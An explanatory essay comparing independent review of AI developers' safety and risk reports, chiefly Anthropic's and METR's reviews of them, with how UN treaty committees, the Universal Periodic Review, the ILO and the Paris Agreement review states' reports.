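# Independent review of AI developers' safety reports, with lessons from treaty monitoring

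## What safety reports are and why outsiders check them

A safety report is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer states what risks its models pose and how it manages them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, all publish such reports, and outsiders have begun to check them. An external review is an assessment of a safety report by people outside the company, who usually see some evidence that the public cannot.

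For decades, governments that join one of the main United Nations human rights treaties have had to report periodically on how they carry it out. A committee of independent experts reads each report, questions the government's delegates and publishes its criticism, but it cannot fine anyone. AI developers and their reviewers are building a comparable practice almost from scratch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls external review an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

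### Framework, system card and risk report

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states in advance how it will assess and limit severe risks, so that outsiders can compare its later conduct with what it said it would do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. The core of Anthropic's framework is a list of capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model calls for stronger protection) and the protections required at each. One threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed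 and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a single model. The card mostly reports test results on what the model can do, including how it could help someone who wanted to cause harm. System cards vary a good deal. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the system card did not mention any pre-release safety tests.

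The risk report is the newest of these documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run in October 2025. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. The first full edition followed in February 2026, and Anthropic has promised a new one every three to six months. A risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. It describes protections as well as abilities, and it ends with an overall rating and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risk. The report is structured as an argument. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the section on misaligned models (models that act on aims their developers did not intend) is built on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Williams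 and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions in this structured way, which is why so much of the experience of reviewing such reports comes from Anthropic.

A developer's statement about one model can differ from its statement about the company as a whole without contradicting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives an example from November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated AI research. A day later, it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important statement.

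### What a "very low" rating rested on

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated four kinds of catastrophic risk and gave the lowest rating, "very low", to the risk from automated research and development. The worry is that AI could speed up research so much that the balance of power shifts within or between countries, or that people lose control of what the AI systems are doing. The report briefly argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not do the full job of an entry-level researcher and so was a long way from automating the work of a whole laboratory.

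The evidence for the first step was more mixed than the rating suggests:

- On the hard part of a standard set of programming problems, the model solved about 21 of 45 on average.
- On one internal set of research tasks it had reached the top of the scale, or nearly, on most tasks. A test in that state can no longer show how much better a model has become.
- On a second internal set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The designer of the test had set that line by judgement. The model scored 0.613.
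- In a survey of 16 technical staff, nobody thought that the model could probably be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.
- The company's own tracking showed fairly steady progress over the past year, an estimate in which it had low confidence.

So the test meant to rule out the threshold had narrowly failed. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the rating rested primarily on the survey.

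The survey covered only sixteen people, all of whom work for the company whose product they were judging. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling what researchers get done does not necessarily double the pace of progress, but these estimates may still be less reassuring to a reader who worries more about acceleration than about replacement. The rating may well have been right, but an outsider could not establish that from the report. Anthropic (2026) was fairly open about this difficulty, writing in the same month that ruling out its earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

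### Why a self-written report is weak evidence

A developer writing a safety report chooses the tests and sets the thresholds for passing, and it can later change those thresholds. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic updated two of them, the one for automated AI research and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. It disclosed both changes, and there can be good reasons for such a change. An earlier amendment, for example, clarified a phrase that readers had found ambiguous. But anyone comparing the February and August ratings has to check first whether the threshold changed.

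The developer writing a safety report also decides what to leave out. Anthropic has committed to disclosing each redaction (information removed before publication) and to trying to give a brief reason. Its permitted grounds include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. Readers cannot detect omissions that a developer does not disclose. DeepSeek may have tested v3.2 without publishing the results, or it may have run no tests, and Transformer could not tell which. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi came away from the August edition with a somewhat better opinion of the company, presuming that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it", but a report's contents cannot confirm that presumption.

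An honest report can also have consequences that a developer wants to avoid. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic later said it rewrote the framework partly because the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. They welcome much of the new version but describe the company as "grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

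In one small case from October 2026, Anthropic declared in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a safety goal almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting such flaws. Anthropic based the claim on its own comparison of its system with the bounty results. It had announced this method in advance, which counts in its favour, but it was still assessing its own work.

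These reports have value because staff know their systems far better than any outsider, and companies do publish information that hurts them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August report disclosed that the contractor chats had run for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. In the same report, Anthropic gave itself a worse verdict than it had in February. An admission against a company's own interest is good evidence, but a reassuring statement from the same company is much weaker evidence, because both careful and careless companies would publish it.

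Treaty reports have this weakness too, because a government writes the state report on its own conduct. It selects the statistics, and it can describe a law at length but say little about whether the police obey it, or omit a prison or province altogether. The committees therefore also read alternative reports from civil society groups and other outsiders.

### Testing, auditing, reviewing and inspecting

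A developer might claim that its filters keep the risk from biological weapons very low. Outsiders can check such a claim in several ways, and treating one as a substitute for another causes much confusion.

A tester gives the model tasks, in this case requests designed to get past the filters, and counts how many succeed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of testing by outsiders. They can re-run the company's own tests, which may reveal scoring mistakes or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Or they can use their own methods, which may reveal problems the company never looked for.

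An auditor compares conduct with a rule. If a company promised filters in its framework, the auditor checks whether it kept the promise. Anthropic plans to commission such a check about once a year, limited to procedure and excluding what it calls substantive outcomes. One lapse that Anthropic reported from its first year under the policy was a round of evaluations that finished three days after the deadline. An auditor would have to record that as a breach, even though it reveals almost nothing about whether a model was dangerous.

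A reviewer of the reasoning checks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, for example whether the test results and the description of the filters support the words "very low". The Frontier Model Forum lists faults to look for: taking a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, using favourable data and dismissing the rest, arguing in a circle, and underestimating attackers' resourcefulness. A reviewer can accept one of a report's conclusions and doubt another. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

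An inspector visits the site and checks whether what was described is really there, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's staff do at nuclear plants. At an AI company, the inspector would look at servers, logs and staff more than buildings.

The eleven-month gap shows why the distinction matters. Someone testing the public product during those months would presumably have found the filters working. Someone reviewing the reasoning would have taken the filters as described, since, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, documents show the intended design but little about how it operates. Only an inspector, or an auditor with access to the same records, could have found the gap, because it was in the logs. An embedded assessment, in which outside reviewers get access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, comes closest to inspection, though so far it takes place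 only at the company's invitation.

### Criticism and sanction

Reviewers have the power to criticise if they may publish an adverse finding without the consent of the party they reviewed. Anthropic grants this power in its framework. External reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including complaints about how the company treated them. Their criticism is not binding, because under the same framework the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on what the company develops or releases.

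Besides this power, an outside body may have any of three stronger ones, each separate from the others. It may be able to demand information, so that it does not depend on what the company chooses to show. It may be able to impose fines, which make bad conduct expensive, though a rich firm may decide to pay. Or it may be able to stop a release without having to persuade the company. Powers like these normally come from a statute, and laws that require safety reports now exist in California, New York and the European Union.

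In a post on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed separate roles for independent evaluators and regulators. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the evaluators would work inside the companies with an employee's access, while regulators would be able to block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. In the same post, Amodei announced the company's own decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks.

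A critic that cannot impose sanctions therefore works through employees, customers, investors, journalists and legislators. The long record of treaty review is one of the few sources of evidence on whether that is enough. One question is how expert bodies, whose members sit in a personal capacity, differ from political bodies, whose members speak for governments or organised interests, in what they find and whether anyone listens. Another is whether such a critic could oversee AI developers at all, given that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) still describes the companies as the main source of what the public knows about the risks. The last question is what changes when the party under review is a fast-moving private firm. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and the system card for Anthropic's next release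 is dated four days after METR published that review.

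## How expert committees and political bodies review a state's report

Two United Nations (UN) bodies with similar names illustrate expert and political review. The Human Rights Committee, one of ten such treaty committees, consists of eighteen experts. It monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers torture, fair trials, free speech and elections, among other things. The Human Rights Council is a political body of 47 governments. It runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another about their human rights records. Only states that have joined the Covenant have to report to the Committee, whereas the periodic review covers all 193 UN members.

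### The Human Rights Committee, step by step

States that have joined the Covenant nominate candidates and elect the members by secret ballot. Members serve four-year terms and can stand again. The Covenant requires them to have recognised competence in human rights and to serve in their personal capacity. They receive no salary and do not take part in reviews of their own countries.

A review traditionally starts with the state's report. The treaty committee reads it and sends back a list of issues, which are written questions about whatever the report left out or glossed over. Many committees have tried a simplified reporting procedure in which, as Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* explains, the committee sends its questions first and the state's answers become the basis for the review. This makes it harder for a government to write at length about the subjects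 it finds comfortable. AI safety reports still follow the traditional order, with Anthropic writing its risk report and the reviewers responding to what is in it.

Committee members disagree about how well it works to ask a state questions before it writes its report. At the committee chairs' meeting in June 2026, a member of the Committee against Torture, which pioneered the procedure, said that it had made discussions with governments more focused and practical. A member of the racial discrimination committee replied that it was neither simple nor effective, since the previous review already tells a state what its next report should cover. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), the Human Rights Committee has a more basic problem because states miss the one-year deadline for answering its questions.

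Meanwhile, civil society groups send in alternative reports. A local lawyers' group might, for example, describe clients whom the police have beaten. The Committee depends on such material because it does not visit the country under review. Groups can also brief the members in private, but since January 2024 they have not been able to do so by video during formal sessions, and many cannot afford the trip to Geneva. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint statement by civil society organisations, reports that the number of civil society participants at the Human Rights Committee's sessions fell from 220 in 2024 to 94 in 2025. Presumably this is partly because the Committee had to cancel a session in 2025.

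The public dialogue usually takes six hours over two days. Members divide the subjects among themselves and question a delegation of government officials. The delegation can answer vaguely or talk until the time runs out, but the public can watch the session by webcast.

The Committee then agrees on its concluding observations in private and publishes them. The observations cover what the state has done well, what worries the Committee and what it recommends. The government can publish a reply, but it cannot veto the text, which gives the Committee its power to criticise.

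A few of the recommendations get a separate follow-up. The Committee picks those it considers most urgent and asks the state to report on them, within three years under its recent practice, and then it grades each answer:

- **A:** the state has largely done what the Committee asked.
- **B:** it has done part of it.
- **C:** its answer or its action falls short.
- **D:** it has not cooperated, for example by failing to reply.
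- **E:** its measures go against the recommendation or amount to rejecting it.

The last two grades are useful because they separate governments that don't reply from those that openly refuse. Someone who reads only the grades can tell whether a government is slow, absent or opposed.

### The Universal Periodic Review, step by step

Governments prepare for a periodic review with three documents. The state under review writes a national report of about 20 pages. The UN human rights office compiles the findings of UN bodies, including the concluding observations of the treaty committees, and separately summarises submissions from civil society groups and other outsiders. The office's two documents are normally about ten pages each, so they leave out most of the detail. For the review of the United States planned for November 2026, rights groups made 192 submissions, according to Human Rights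 Watch's *Civil Society Call for Scrutiny of United States’ Rights Record* (2026).

The session lasts three and a half hours. A national delegation, sometimes of a dozen officials or more, presents the country's record, and diplomats from other countries ask questions and make recommendations. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the Council. If a hundred governments sign up to speak, each gets little more than a minute, which is enough time to read out two or three recommendations but not to pursue an evasive answer.

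The state then says which recommendations it supports. It "notes" the others, which in effect means declining them. Three or four months after the session, the Council spends 60 minutes adopting the outcome. Magazzeni (2026), in *2026 – Human Rights Council (HRC) at 20*, calls these adoptions "quite formalistic", because most speakers discuss which recommendations the state has supported and say little about what it plans to do. He is the board president of UPR Info, an organisation that follows the procedure, and he would like the hour to go to concrete plans. A long list of supported recommendations is weak evidence of willingness to change, because recommendations range from abolishing a punishment to continuing existing efforts, and a government can support the second kind without changing anything.

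### Six differences

| | Human Rights Committee | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Eighteen experts, whom states elect but who serve in a personal capacity | Governments, through their diplomats |
| By what standard | One treaty, the Covenant, as the Committee interprets it | The UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties the state has joined and its own pledges |
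| On what information | The state report or written answers, alternative reports, UN material and six hours of questions | A national report, a UN compilation, a summary of outside submissions and a session of three and a half hours |
| How specific the criticism is | Usually detailed, with reasons | Often a single sentence, and uneven from one government to the next |
| What the state can refuse | It can report late, stay away or ignore the advice, but it cannot block publication | It can decline any recommendation and, in practice, the whole review |
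| What refusal costs | Published criticism and a poor grade | Bad publicity and a formal decision that records non-cooperation |

UPR Info's *The UPR and Treaty Bodies* says the treaty committees' recommendations "tend to be a bit more specific and detailed" than those from the periodic review, and it advises campaigners to use both sets together. The two processes differ more in what a state can refuse. A treaty committee can review a state that has sent no report, while the Council says it cannot hold a periodic review without the state concerned.

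Neither expert committees nor political bodies can impose sanctions. An expert committee's criticism therefore matters if readers trust the committee's judgement, while a political body's criticism matters if the state cares about its relations with the governments that made it.

### The United States before both bodies

Other governments reviewed the United States in November 2020, and the Human Rights Committee reviewed it in October 2023.

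In 2020, several governments recommended that the United States adopt a moratorium on executions as a step towards abolishing the death penalty, each in a sentence or so. The Committee also called for a moratorium in 2023, but it went into more detail about how American courts impose the punishment, including the risk of racial bias and wrongful convictions. Both reviews gave officials a goal, and the Committee's also identified problems they could fix while the death penalty remained in place.

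Abortion shows how much the timing of a review matters. The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, so governments could not have raised the decision in their 2020 review, but the Committee later could. It told the United States to ensure access to safe and legal abortion and to repeal criminal penalties for women who have abortions and for the people who provide them. Governments were due to review the United States again in November 2025, but it did not attend, and the Council moved the review to November 2026. Foulkes (2026), in *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running*, reports for the American broadcaster NPR that governments had prepared questions on the death penalty and restrictions on abortion for the new date, but no American delegation came to answer them.

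The experts and the governments wanted much the same thing on these two subjects. Their agreement is useful to campaigners, because an American official who dismisses the diplomats as hostile still has to explain why independent specialists reached a similar view.

### How independent the experts are

Governments choose the members of the expert committees that review them, and they do not always choose outsiders. In *Fundamental pillars of the UN human rights system*, a briefing paper for lawyers' groups and others who follow the elections, Morris (2020) found that states often still nominate diplomats, government officials or members of parliament. Few countries select their candidates through an open competition, though the United Kingdom has advertised the position in major newspapers. According to a May 2020 UN note that Morris cites, there was no transparent process for evaluating the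 merits of nominees.

The elections bring in more politics because governments trade votes. One country supports another's candidate in return for help with a different UN post, and expertise may come second. In *The influence of politics on the work of the UN human rights treaty bodies*, Zyberi and Salama draw on research by the political scientist Valentina Carraro, who found that this bargaining is the main way politics gets into the committees. Civil society groups have responded by organising informal public meetings where candidates answer questions about their views, but governments can ignore how a candidate performs.

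In 2018, the Human Rights Committee was completing its official interpretation of the right to life when its chair, Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador, made statements against abortion that contradicted parts of the text. Other members protested. In Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, Carraro suggests that his views probably did not reach the final text, because the committees decide by consensus and one member's bias rarely survives that process. She adds that such statements can still damage a committee's credibility.

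Carraro concludes that most people involved in the system find the committees' overall expertise and independence satisfactory. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people who work within an institution may judge it kindly. Under consensus, members who can block a biased recommendation can presumably also weaken a justified one, and that is harder to observe. Still, a former ambassador on a committee has to persuade colleagues who represent nobody, while a serving ambassador in the periodic review speaks on a government's instructions and does not have to persuade anyone.

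### How governments treat one another

A diplomat who criticises another country's police may represent a government that is negotiating a trade agreement with that country. Diplomats are therefore tempted to ask allies easy questions and save the hard ones for rivals. Carraro calls the result country bias, meaning that states with similar human rights records receive different treatment.

The reaction to the American absence gives some idea of how this works. NDTV's *US fails to appear for its mandatory UN human rights review* reports that in November 2025 Cuba's representative said the US government was afraid of the result. A year later the European Union, whose members are mostly American allies, said it regretted the decision not to take part, according to Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026). Unnamed diplomats quoted in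 Head Topics' *US Boycotts UN Human Rights Review Again; Council Postpones Session to January* (2026) said few states wanted to confront Washington. A second-hand report of anonymous remarks is thin evidence, and caution towards a powerful country is not quite the same as loyalty to a friend, but either would lead a government to soften its criticism.

Criticism biased in this way can still be correct. Cuba has its own reasons for attacking the United States, and some of what it says may be true. But readers have to work out in each case whether a recommendation reflects the evidence or the relationship between the two governments. The state under review can also use the suspicion of bias to dismiss all of the criticism.

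### When a state stays away

The United States never submitted the national report it owed the UN Human Rights Council by 4 August 2025, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *U.S. Failure to Participate in Scheduled Human Rights Review Betrays Nation's Values* (2025). Its delegation did not attend the review on 7 November 2025, and the Council rescheduled it for a year later. The delegation was absent again on 10 November 2026, and the Council postponed the review, without a vote, to the second half of January 2027.

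The State Department said that it gave the UN Human Rights Council "no credibility", accusing it of anti-American rhetoric and of failing to condemn the worst violators of human rights (CBS News, 2026). The United States had withdrawn from the Council in 2025, but the review is obligatory for every UN member, whether or not it belongs to the Council.

The United States is the only state that has failed to appear twice. Israel missed its review in early 2013, also in protest at what it considered bias, and took part about ten months later. The Council seems to hope that patience will work again, but Israel came back after only one absence.

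Rights groups want the Council to hold the review anyway and hear the evidence. Foulkes reports that UN insiders fear the precedent. Even North Korea takes part, but if reviews could go ahead without the state, other governments might also stay away and leave rights groups to present their evidence with no state there to respond. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) makes the opposite argument about precedent, that if nothing happens to a state that stays away, others will conclude that attendance is optional. The organisation proposes a compromise. The UN's human rights chief would brief the Council in March 2027 on the situation in the United States, with victims and civil society groups taking part.

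The second argument seems stronger after two absences. If a review requires the state's presence, any state can veto its own review for as long as its government can bear the embarrassment. The treaty committees can formally avoid this problem by reviewing a state that hasn't submitted a report, but they hardly ever do. UN staff told the chairs in June 2026 that only one committee had done so in the previous two years.

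An AI developer can avoid review with much less publicity than a state can, because no one has set a date for its review. It can simply not invite a reviewer.

### Late reports and long queues

Most governments report late rather than boycott the process. Only 14 per cent of states submitted their reports to the treaty committees on time, according to a 2022 UN report cited by Zyberi and Salama. Even so, the committees could not keep up. At the end of 2021, after the pandemic had stopped most reviews for more than a year, 441 state reports were awaiting review, and the committees could handle about 140 a year.

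By January 2026 the queue had shortened to 332 reports, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, a compilation of official figures by a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders. The queue probably shrank because the committees have been receiving far fewer reports since 2019, not because they are making progress. They now review fewer reports as well. UN staff expected them to complete about 86 reviews in 2026. At that rate, the January queue would take almost four years to clear, even if no new reports arrived. For two of the committees, the staff estimated five years.

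The immediate cause is a lack of money. Some UN members pay their contributions late or not at all, and the organisation has cut meetings to save cash. ISHR reports that the committees lost 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025, which delayed 39 reviews. UN staff told the chairs that the committees had lost 40 per cent of their meetings in 2025 and would lose 43 per cent in 2026. The two sources may be counting different things. The Human Rights Committee cancelled its autumn session in 2025, for the first time. For 2026, governments also cut 18 of the staff posts that support the committees, a 16 per cent reduction from 2025.

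Political bodies have to save money too. In December 2025, a senior UN official warned that the staff who run the periodic review would struggle to deliver reviews on schedule. Still, the Human Rights Council adopted the outcomes of 13 reviews at its session in June and July 2026, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

The committees also depend on money from the states they review, a dependence that has little to do with elections. One speaker at the chairs' meeting pointed out that two countries account for 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Either could weaken a committee simply by paying late, without making any threat. Meanwhile, the experts do more of their work online between sessions, unpaid. One member objected that this was not really voluntary work for people with jobs, since their employers were subsidising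 the UN.

The rules for sharing out meeting time make things worse. Under a formula the UN General Assembly adopted in 2014, a committee's meeting time depends on how many reports it has received in recent years, at a rate of two and a half reports per week. If states send fewer reports, the committee gets less time, even when many overdue reports might still arrive. A government that sees a queue of four or five years has less reason to finish its report, which will be out of date by the time the committee reads it. The chairs discussed this in June without finding a solution.

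The racial discrimination committee now offers the simplified procedure only to states whose reports are long overdue, to encourage them to report. States that reported on time have complained that they feel penalised.

In 2022, the committee chairs agreed on a fixed calendar under which every state would be reviewed every eight years, with a shorter follow-up review in between. Governments would no longer control the timing, and committees would have to review even states that had sent no report. The calendar would require far more meeting time than the committees have. UN staff calculated that, with two sessions a year, it would take about 18 years on average to review every state that has joined a treaty. The committees can cope with their present workload only because so many governments fail to report. Zyberi and Salama quote a UN explanation of how the system keeps working, which lists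 the dedication of unpaid experts, the support of UN staff and "States' non-compliance with reporting obligations".

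## Combining expert findings with political pressure

The UN's expert treaty committees and its periodic review by diplomats operate in parallel. The diplomats receive a summary of the experts' findings but do not have to raise them. In other systems, experts first examine a state's report, and representatives of governments or organised interests then question the state about it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets standards for work, has done this since 1926.

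### How the ILO reviews a state

The ILO has 187 member states, but governments share power with employers and workers. Its executive, the Governing Body, has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, and all three groups send delegates to the annual conference. States that ratify an ILO convention must report on how they apply it, normally every three years for the most important conventions and every six years for the rest.

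The reports go first to the Committee of Experts. The Governing Body appoints its 20 members in their individual capacity. They work from documents, comparing a government's report with its laws and with comments from unions and employers' associations. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains that the experts send a "direct request" if the problem is mainly technical or they need more information, and write an "observation" if they find a serious failure.

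Suppose the law lets a labour ministry dissolve a trade union without going to court. In an observation, the experts would identify the provision, explain why it conflicts with the convention and ask the government to change it. But they publish several hundred observations a year in a long report, so the ministry could reasonably hope that nobody at home would notice.

The second stage makes that less likely. At the conference each June, the Conference Committee on the Application of Standards, made up of government, employer and worker delegates, calls some of the governments to answer. The spokespeople for the employers and the workers first agree on a preliminary list of 40 cases, which the ILO publishes at least 30 days before the conference. They then cut it to a final list that the committee has time to hear, which in most recent years has had 24 cases. Every case has to come from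 the experts' observations.

Governments take no part in this negotiation, so they cannot use it to protect their allies. Under the committee's working methods, the two groups consider how serious and persistent a problem is, how the government has responded so far and whether a discussion is likely to help. They also try to balance regions and types of convention, so the list is not a ranking of the 24 worst offenders. The experts have some influence too. They can mark an observation with a "double footnote" to ask the government to explain itself to the conference, and the two groups by custom include those cases.

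At the hearing, the government speaks first, often through its labour minister. The employers' and workers' spokespeople respond, and other delegates follow. The minister may have to listen to a union leader from the same country contradict the official account in front of other governments. This cannot happen in the main session of the periodic review, where only states speak. The committee then adopts conclusions by consensus. It might ask the government to amend the law, accept a visit from ILO officials and report back to the experts before their next meeting. It highlights the worst cases in a special paragraph of its report to the full conference.

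A government that attends the conference cannot avoid criticism by skipping its hearing, because the committee may discuss the case without it. A government that sends no delegation still gets some protection, because the committee then does not discuss the substance of the case and only records that it was important.

The experts' work makes the hearing more precise. The experts have already established what the law says and whether it breaches the convention, so delegates can spend their time on why the government has not changed the law. In turn, the hearing requires a minister to respond to the experts in public, which they cannot bring about on their own.

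### The dispute of 2012

Convention No. 87, which the ILO adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association. It gives unions the right to organise their activities and formulate their programmes, but its text does not include the word "strike". The experts gradually found a right to strike in it. In 1959, they wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1992, they considered strikes part of the right to organise activities.

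The employers' group had been objecting since 1989. It argued that the experts had misread the convention and that they had no authority to interpret it, because the ILO's constitution gives that task to the International Court of Justice. The second argument was broader because it would apply to every convention the experts supervise. The workers' group defended both the experts' reading and their role.

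At the conference in June 2012, the employers refused to discuss cases that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. The employers and workers could not agree on a list of cases, and the committee discussed none that year. Governments that the experts had criticised over forced labour or child labour therefore escaped questioning, although the dispute did not concern them.

The procedure for choosing cases made this possible. Both groups must agree on the list of cases, so either can stop the second stage by refusing. The employers could not stop the first stage this way, and the experts continued to write about strikes. In 2022, for example, they asked the Pacific state of Kiribati to amend its law on strikes, and Kiribati later told them it had done so.

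Hearings resumed in 2013, but the employers kept much of what they had gained. According to the International Court of Justice, the conference committee has since 2012 avoided addressing the right to strike in its conclusions on individual cases under Convention No. 87. The experts may still send a detailed observation to a government that bans strikes, but the committee will not endorse the part about strikes.

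The employers also wanted the experts' reports to include a caveat that the views in them had no legal authority and that no body representing all three groups had approved them. The experts have since described their mandate in each report, acknowledging that their opinions are not binding and attributing the opinions' persuasive value to the committee's impartiality and experience.

The employers had a reasonable complaint about procedure, because the experts had developed a contested reading over decades and no one had ruled on whether it was right. But their broader argument, that the experts may not interpret conventions, went too far. An expert cannot say whether a law complies with a convention without deciding what the convention requires, so a committee barred from interpretation can do little more than check that governments have submitted their reports. Another ILO body, the Committee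 on Freedom of Association, had also reached the same view of strikes, which was awkward for the employers because a third of its 18 members come from their group, although they serve in an individual capacity.

### What the Court settled

The workers' group and 36 governments asked for a referral to the Court (ILO, 2023). The Governing Body agreed in November 2023, by 33 votes to 21 according to CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute. The workers had originally proposed asking whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, and whether the experts were competent to say so and to specify the limits of the right. The Governing Body dropped the second question before the vote.

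At the hearings in October 2025, Roberto Suárez Santos argued for the employers that national rules on strikes differ widely, such as on whether they cover emergency services, and that reading an abstract right to strike into the convention could not resolve those differences. Harold Koh, for the unions, warned that if the Court ruled against the right, employers would contest it country by country, starting where courts were compliant and civil society was weak. The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* quotes both men.

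In its opinion of 21 May 2026, the Court found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges reasoned that a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word, and one of the main ways unions defend their members' interests. When the convention was being drafted in 1948, the ILO's own staff had apparently agreed with several governments that it dealt with freedom of association and not with strikes. But the judges considered the drafting history inconclusive, because most of the discussion had been about whether public officials could strike.

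The opinion strengthens the experts' position. The Court held that it may give "great weight" to what the ILO's supervisory bodies say, although it is not obliged to follow them. It used their view to confirm a conclusion it had already reached from the text and from other treaties. It also refused to treat the experts' long-standing view as proof that governments agreed, since several had openly objected. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* takes the opinion as support for the importance of the committees' pronouncements, which seems fair.

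Much of the original dispute is still open, however, because the judges said they were not determining the content or scope of the right, or the conditions for using it. An employer can now accept that a right to strike exists and still reject everything the experts say about whether nurses or air traffic controllers have it. The question that the Governing Body dropped would have addressed this.

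Advisory opinions are not legally binding, as the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) notes. But the ILO's constitution requires members to refer disputes over interpretation to the Court "for decision", so an ILO group that ignored the Court's opinion would be in a weak position. The Malaysia-based Third World Network reported that the Governing Body was expected to consider its next steps in November 2026. The Rio Times' *UN Labour Body Re-Elects Togo’s Houngbo* (2026) covers the election of the ILO's head at that session but mentions no decision on strikes.

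The employers first objected 37 years before the Court answered. The ILO could have asked the Court much earlier, because its rules did not require it to exhaust internal negotiations first.

### The Paris Agreement and the question experts may not ask

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions and reports every two years on its emissions and its progress towards the target. The agreement requires reviews of these reports to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. The detailed rules that governments adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018 reflect this requirement.

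A team of technical experts reviews each report first. Governments nominate the experts to a common roster, but team members serve in a personal capacity and do not review their own country. They check whether the report follows the rules, consider the country's progress towards its target and list areas for improvement. The team issues a recommendation if the report breaks a mandatory rule and an "encouragement" if it falls short of an optional one. The government can comment on the draft before the team publishes the final version.

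Other governments then ask questions, first in writing and later at a public session where the country presents its progress. Every country is supposed to go through both stages, so nobody has to negotiate a list of cases, as happens at the ILO. The climate secretariat publishes a record of the questions and answers, but the session does not end in a verdict.

The Katowice rules also bar the experts from making political judgements. The experts may not review whether a country's target is adequate or appropriate, whether its domestic actions are adequate, or whether it gives enough support to poorer countries. Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet the standard reporting rules may use looser ones, and the experts may not question a country's decision to do so.

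Suppose one country has promised only that its emissions will grow more slowly, a target it will meet without doing anything, and its report is flawless. Another has promised to halve its emissions and is making real progress, but its figures for agriculture are incomplete. The experts would have more to criticise in the second country's report, so someone comparing the two reviews could easily conclude that the second country was doing worse.

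Part of this restriction is reasonable. How much a country should cut its emissions depends on its wealth, its past emissions and what other countries are doing, and technical knowledge cannot settle disputes about how to weigh these fairly. Many governments would probably have rejected a review in which outsiders told them their fair share. The ban on judging domestic actions is harder to defend, because the experts are well placed to answer questions that are mostly empirical, such as whether a subsidy for electric cars is large enough to meet a given target.

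These prohibitions apply to the experts, not to the governments in the second stage. A diplomat could ask another country why its target is so low, but would have no expert finding to cite and might be asked the same about their own country's target. The agreement deals with adequacy mainly through a global stocktake every five years, in which governments assess their collective progress. In the first, in 2023, they concluded that the world was not on track but did not identify which countries were responsible. Independent groups have taken on that task, including Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates individual governments' targets and policies on a scale whose lowest rating is "critically insufficient". It can be blunter than the official experts because it needs nobody's permission, but governments have no duty to respond to it.

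### Nuclear safety without an expert committee

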